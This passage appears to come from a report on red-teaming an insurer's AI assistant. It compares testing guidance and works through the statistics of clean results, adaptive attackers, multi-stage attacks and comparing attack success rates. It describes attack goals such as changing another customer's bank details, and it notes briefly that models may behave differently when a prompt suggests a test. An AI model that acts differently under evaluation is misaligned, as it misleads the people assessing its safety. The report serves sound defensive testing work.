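| CREST's Security Testing of AI | Documents, memory, tools and connected software | An accredited firm | The firm's own method, which CREST reviews |
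| Singapore's kit and accreditation | Whole application, for five risks | The insurer can hire an accredited firm | Set thresholds, test, assess the results |

The sources agree most about scope. Nearly all of them recommend that the insurer test the assistant as customers use it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that this is because people encounter both the features and the risks of AI through applications.

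ISO/IEC 42001 is the main exception, because an insurer that rated fraud as a low risk could leave it out.

| Source | Pass mark | Independence | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Tech | Silent, though successful attacks should fall | Silent | Implied by its metrics |
| Forrester | Silent | Silent | Silent on retests after fixes |
| OWASP's 2025 guide | The insurer sets it before testing | Left to the insurer | Continue after launch |
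| Japan's guide | Define a successful attack beforehand; silent on release | Attack planner independent of the system's manager | After fixes and certain changes |
| Microsoft's advice to customers | Silent | Some testers who did not build the product | Repeated rounds |
| NIST's profile | The insurer sets a minimum for launch | Testers who did not develop the model | To check that fixes work |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42119-2 | The insurer writes the criteria | Outside auditor; testers can be the insurer's own | Repeat model tests after launch |
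| ETSI's baseline | Must withstand attacks, with no figure | Recommended | Recommended after a major update |
| CREST's Security Testing of AI | Silent | Outside firm | Silent |
| Singapore's kit and accreditation | The insurer sets it | Outside firm, if the insurer hires an accredited one | An accredited firm's result excludes later updates |

No source gives a number for the pass mark. As with Singapore's kit, a customer therefore learns little from a "passed" result unless the insurer also publishes its pass mark.

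The sources differ most on independence. ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI's baseline and, on a literal reading, NIST's profile would allow the programmers who connected the assistant to the customer records to test their own work. This would conflict with the Japanese guide if the programmers reported to the manager responsible for the assistant.

The insurer can usually satisfy all the sources by following the strictest one on each point. Hiring an outside firm that reports to senior management would satisfy every entry in the independence column except Microsoft's wish for some ordinary users among the testers. A few differences force a choice, such as whether to start with open-ended attacks, as Microsoft advises, or with benchmarks, as Singapore advises.

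Much of the apparent variety in AI guidance is repetition. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) describe how their research centre at Georgetown University reduced 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents to 258. They also criticise guidance for setting high-level goals without explaining how to reach them, and the blank and vague entries in these tables support this criticism.

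Stricter legal duties could apply in two cases. The EU AI Act would treat the assistant as high-risk if the insurer used it to price life or health cover for individuals. Regulators could also select a large EU insurer for the threat-led tests that banks undergo.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to change a stranger's bank details and fail every time. The true success rate might still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

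Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

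*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 attempts the limit is 1%. An assistant with a true rate of 1% or more would produce a clean record over that many attempts no more than about one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

If attempts succeed at the 1% limit, as with the shop's chatbot, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

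*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the first three counts below. The fourth comes from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

| Clean attempts | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1% |

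To keep the chance of a success in 100 tries below 5%, the insurer would need about 5,840 clean attempts. It could instead lock an account after five refused changes. At a 1% success rate, five tries give a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵), so the lock and 299 clean attempts provide about the same assurance as 5,840 clean attempts without the lock. A thief with many stolen accounts could get around the lock, so the insurer would also need to watch for refusals across accounts.

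Medicine uses the same 3/*n* rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before relying on a zero. For a red team, the equivalent question is what share of successful attacks its judge would catch. If the judge catches only half, 300 attempts with no detected success give an upper limit of 2%, not 1%. The insurer can largely avoid this problem for bank details by checking the records directly, but it would still need a judge to detect misleading statements about cover.

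### Why 300 prompts may not be 300 attempts

More attempts are cheap, since model usage for 29,956 of them would cost about $1,500 at the 5 cents per probe that Netguru estimated. Independent attempts are harder to get, because testers usually write a few templates and produce many variations of each. If the assistant resists one variation, it will probably resist the others.

Kaur suggests a standard correction from survey statistics, as an approximation:

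effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose the insurer's 300 attempts come from 12 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1. The attempts are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. In Singapore's pilot, the 680 attacks on the Malaysian chatbot came from 68 prompts, so with the same correlation they would be equivalent to about 358 independent attacks.

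### Attackers who learn

Attackers who adapt violate both assumptions behind the 3/*n* rule, that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If the assistant refuses to change the bank details but mentions that it needs a policy number, the attacker will include one in the next attempt, which is then more likely to succeed.

Attackers can also search for the one method that works. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a request, of which exactly one always succeeds and the rest always fail. Testers who try 300 at random have a 70% chance of missing it. An attacker who tries all 1,000 is certain to find it, and can then reuse it or sell it. The average success rate of 0.1% no longer matters once somebody knows which phrasing works.

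Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. Three testers who each attack the assistant for a day have completed three trials. If all three fail, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives an upper limit of 63% on the success rate of such a campaign. A limit of 10% would take 29 failed campaigns by testers who don't share notes, and few insurers would pay for that.

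Skilled testing can be better value than it looks, because one good campaign can reveal more than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a tester breaks into 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a sound system as against a weak one. If the tester breaks into 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a sound system. A reported attack success rate does not distinguish between these two cases. The percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real testers.

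The insurer could estimate these rates by giving the testers several copies of the assistant and planting a flaw in only some of them. Kaur says laboratories often build models suitable for this kind of check but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### Attacks with several stages

A theft from the insurer might take four stages: pass the identity check, open another customer's record, change the bank details and get a claim paid. Testers could use a prepared account to start at each stage in turn and make ten attempts there.

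If all 40 attempts fail, the strength of the evidence depends on how much progress a real attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a record just like this one, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. Its target was 97.5% confidence that an attacker had at most a 1% chance of completing all four stages. The record meets that target for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but for only ten if the attacker keeps all progress.

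The insurer can therefore get more assurance from the same test by ending the session after any refused change and requiring a new identity check. This works only if the attacker cannot skip a stage or find another route. The calculation also assumes that a real attacker never has a better chance at any stage than the testers did, whatever the attacker has already learned. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this assumption.

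A second safeguard can also add less than it seems to. Suppose a filter misses 10% of malicious requests and the staff who review changes miss 20%. If the two fail independently, 2% get past both. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows for anything from 0 to 10%. The figure could be near 10% if the same convincing letters fool both the filter and the staff.

### Comparing two success rates

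The insurer might also want to compare two suppliers, one reporting an attack success rate of 2% and the other 6%. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. First, the two rates must estimate comparable things. Red-team studies break this condition when they compare the best of many tries with a single try, which is like judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. Second, each test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

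The second condition can fail before anyone sends a prompt. One study reported that attacks involving political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted, succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. A supplier could produce an alarming or flattering rate by counting requests that the assistant should answer.

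The unit of counting can cause confusion too. Kaur cites the published report on Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. That is the number customers would care about, because they receive individual replies.

Even a fair comparison of two systems needs a large test. Kaur calculates that if one system fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that a single system's failure rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts, if none of them causes a failure. An insurer with a small budget would do better to set a limit for each serious harm and check both suppliers' systems against it than to rank them by failure rate.

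An organisation that wants to rank two assistants should hire one firm to test both, with the same goals, number of tries and access, and should measure the judge's errors separately for each. It should also keep every reply, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that flawed comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed records.

### What the government institutes have agreed

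*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026), guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on models and score the answers automatically. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, so the insurer cannot use it to work out how to attack the assistant or what it means when a test finds no problems.

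Some of its advice is still useful for red-teaming. In any comparison, evaluators should use the same scoring rules and judges for every model. They need not always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. The insurer could therefore give testers the same time and goals for each supplier's assistant, but let them adapt their attacks to it. Identical prompts would favour whichever supplier had already trained its assistant to resist them.

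NAAIMES also warns evaluators not to refine their prompts on the questions they use for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refinement and the rest for the final test. A red team could split its goals in the same way. Testers might develop their methods on changes of address, then use them on changes of bank details and report only the second set of results. Otherwise the reported rate would partly reflect how long they had practised on the same requests.

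Some of the other advice, such as repeating trials and checking automated judges against people, also appears in other guides. Evaluators should also record the exact model version and provider. This matters to a company that buys its model, because two providers can serve the same model with different settings and get different results. NAAIMES adds that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. An invented customer called "Test User 1" could therefore make the results less realistic.

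The AI Security Institute says the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. The network has also pointed to advice from its French member for evaluators with limited resources. These evaluators should first decide which results would change what the client does next. The insurer should not pay for testing if it would launch the assistant whatever the testers found.

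### Should a specification be vague or strict?

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that vague guidance lets organisations give red teams too few resources, restrict them unrealistically and "claim compliance while remaining vulnerable". They want specifications to state how much expert time and money a test needs, which aggressive tactics testers may use, and how soon the organisation must fix what they find.

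They are writing about AI developers defending their models against the best-resourced governments. Their proposed tests include malware, social engineering and attempts to enter buildings, far more than the insurer needs for its assistant. But the insurer could use the loophole they describe too. It could follow NIST's suggestion to "perform AI red-teaming" by having one employee type insults into the assistant for an afternoon. Some companies would take advantage of this, as shown by the engineer in China whose employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant firm in its industry.

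Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for bias. Irregular's interest is a reason to doubt how much testing the authors think companies should buy, but less of a reason to doubt their warning, which anyone can check against the wording of the guides.

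Gekker and colleagues accept that some organisations will reject rules that are too rigid. Detailed rules also go out of date. Crichton and colleagues observe that as AI advances, the more granular recommendations "become a moving target" for those who write them and those who follow them. They add that many established practices will continue to apply because AI models are still software.

That distinction settles much of the dispute. The insurer could be strict about the parts that change slowly, such as who reads the report, and refer to a current list for the attacks. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the repair deadlines, which come from an example given by Gekker and colleagues.

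| Vague wording | Wording an outsider could check | How it would age |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out adversarial testing | Ten tester-days, at least five of them unscripted | Slowly, though better tools may change the number |
| Cover current threats | Use the latest ATLAS release and record its date | It updates itself |
| Fix serious problems promptly | Two weeks for urgent flaws, four for high-priority ones, then a retest | Slowly |
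| Show that records are secure | No success in 299 independent attempts at each forbidden change | The number must rise if attackers can try more often |

A minimum still tends to become the normal amount. If the contract requires ten days, testers have little reason to work an eleventh, and a bored tester can do very little in the five unscripted days. Gekker and colleagues would pay testers in a way that rewards thorough searching. The insurer could also use its planted flaws to detect this problem, because a team that spends its ten days searching half-heartedly will probably miss them.
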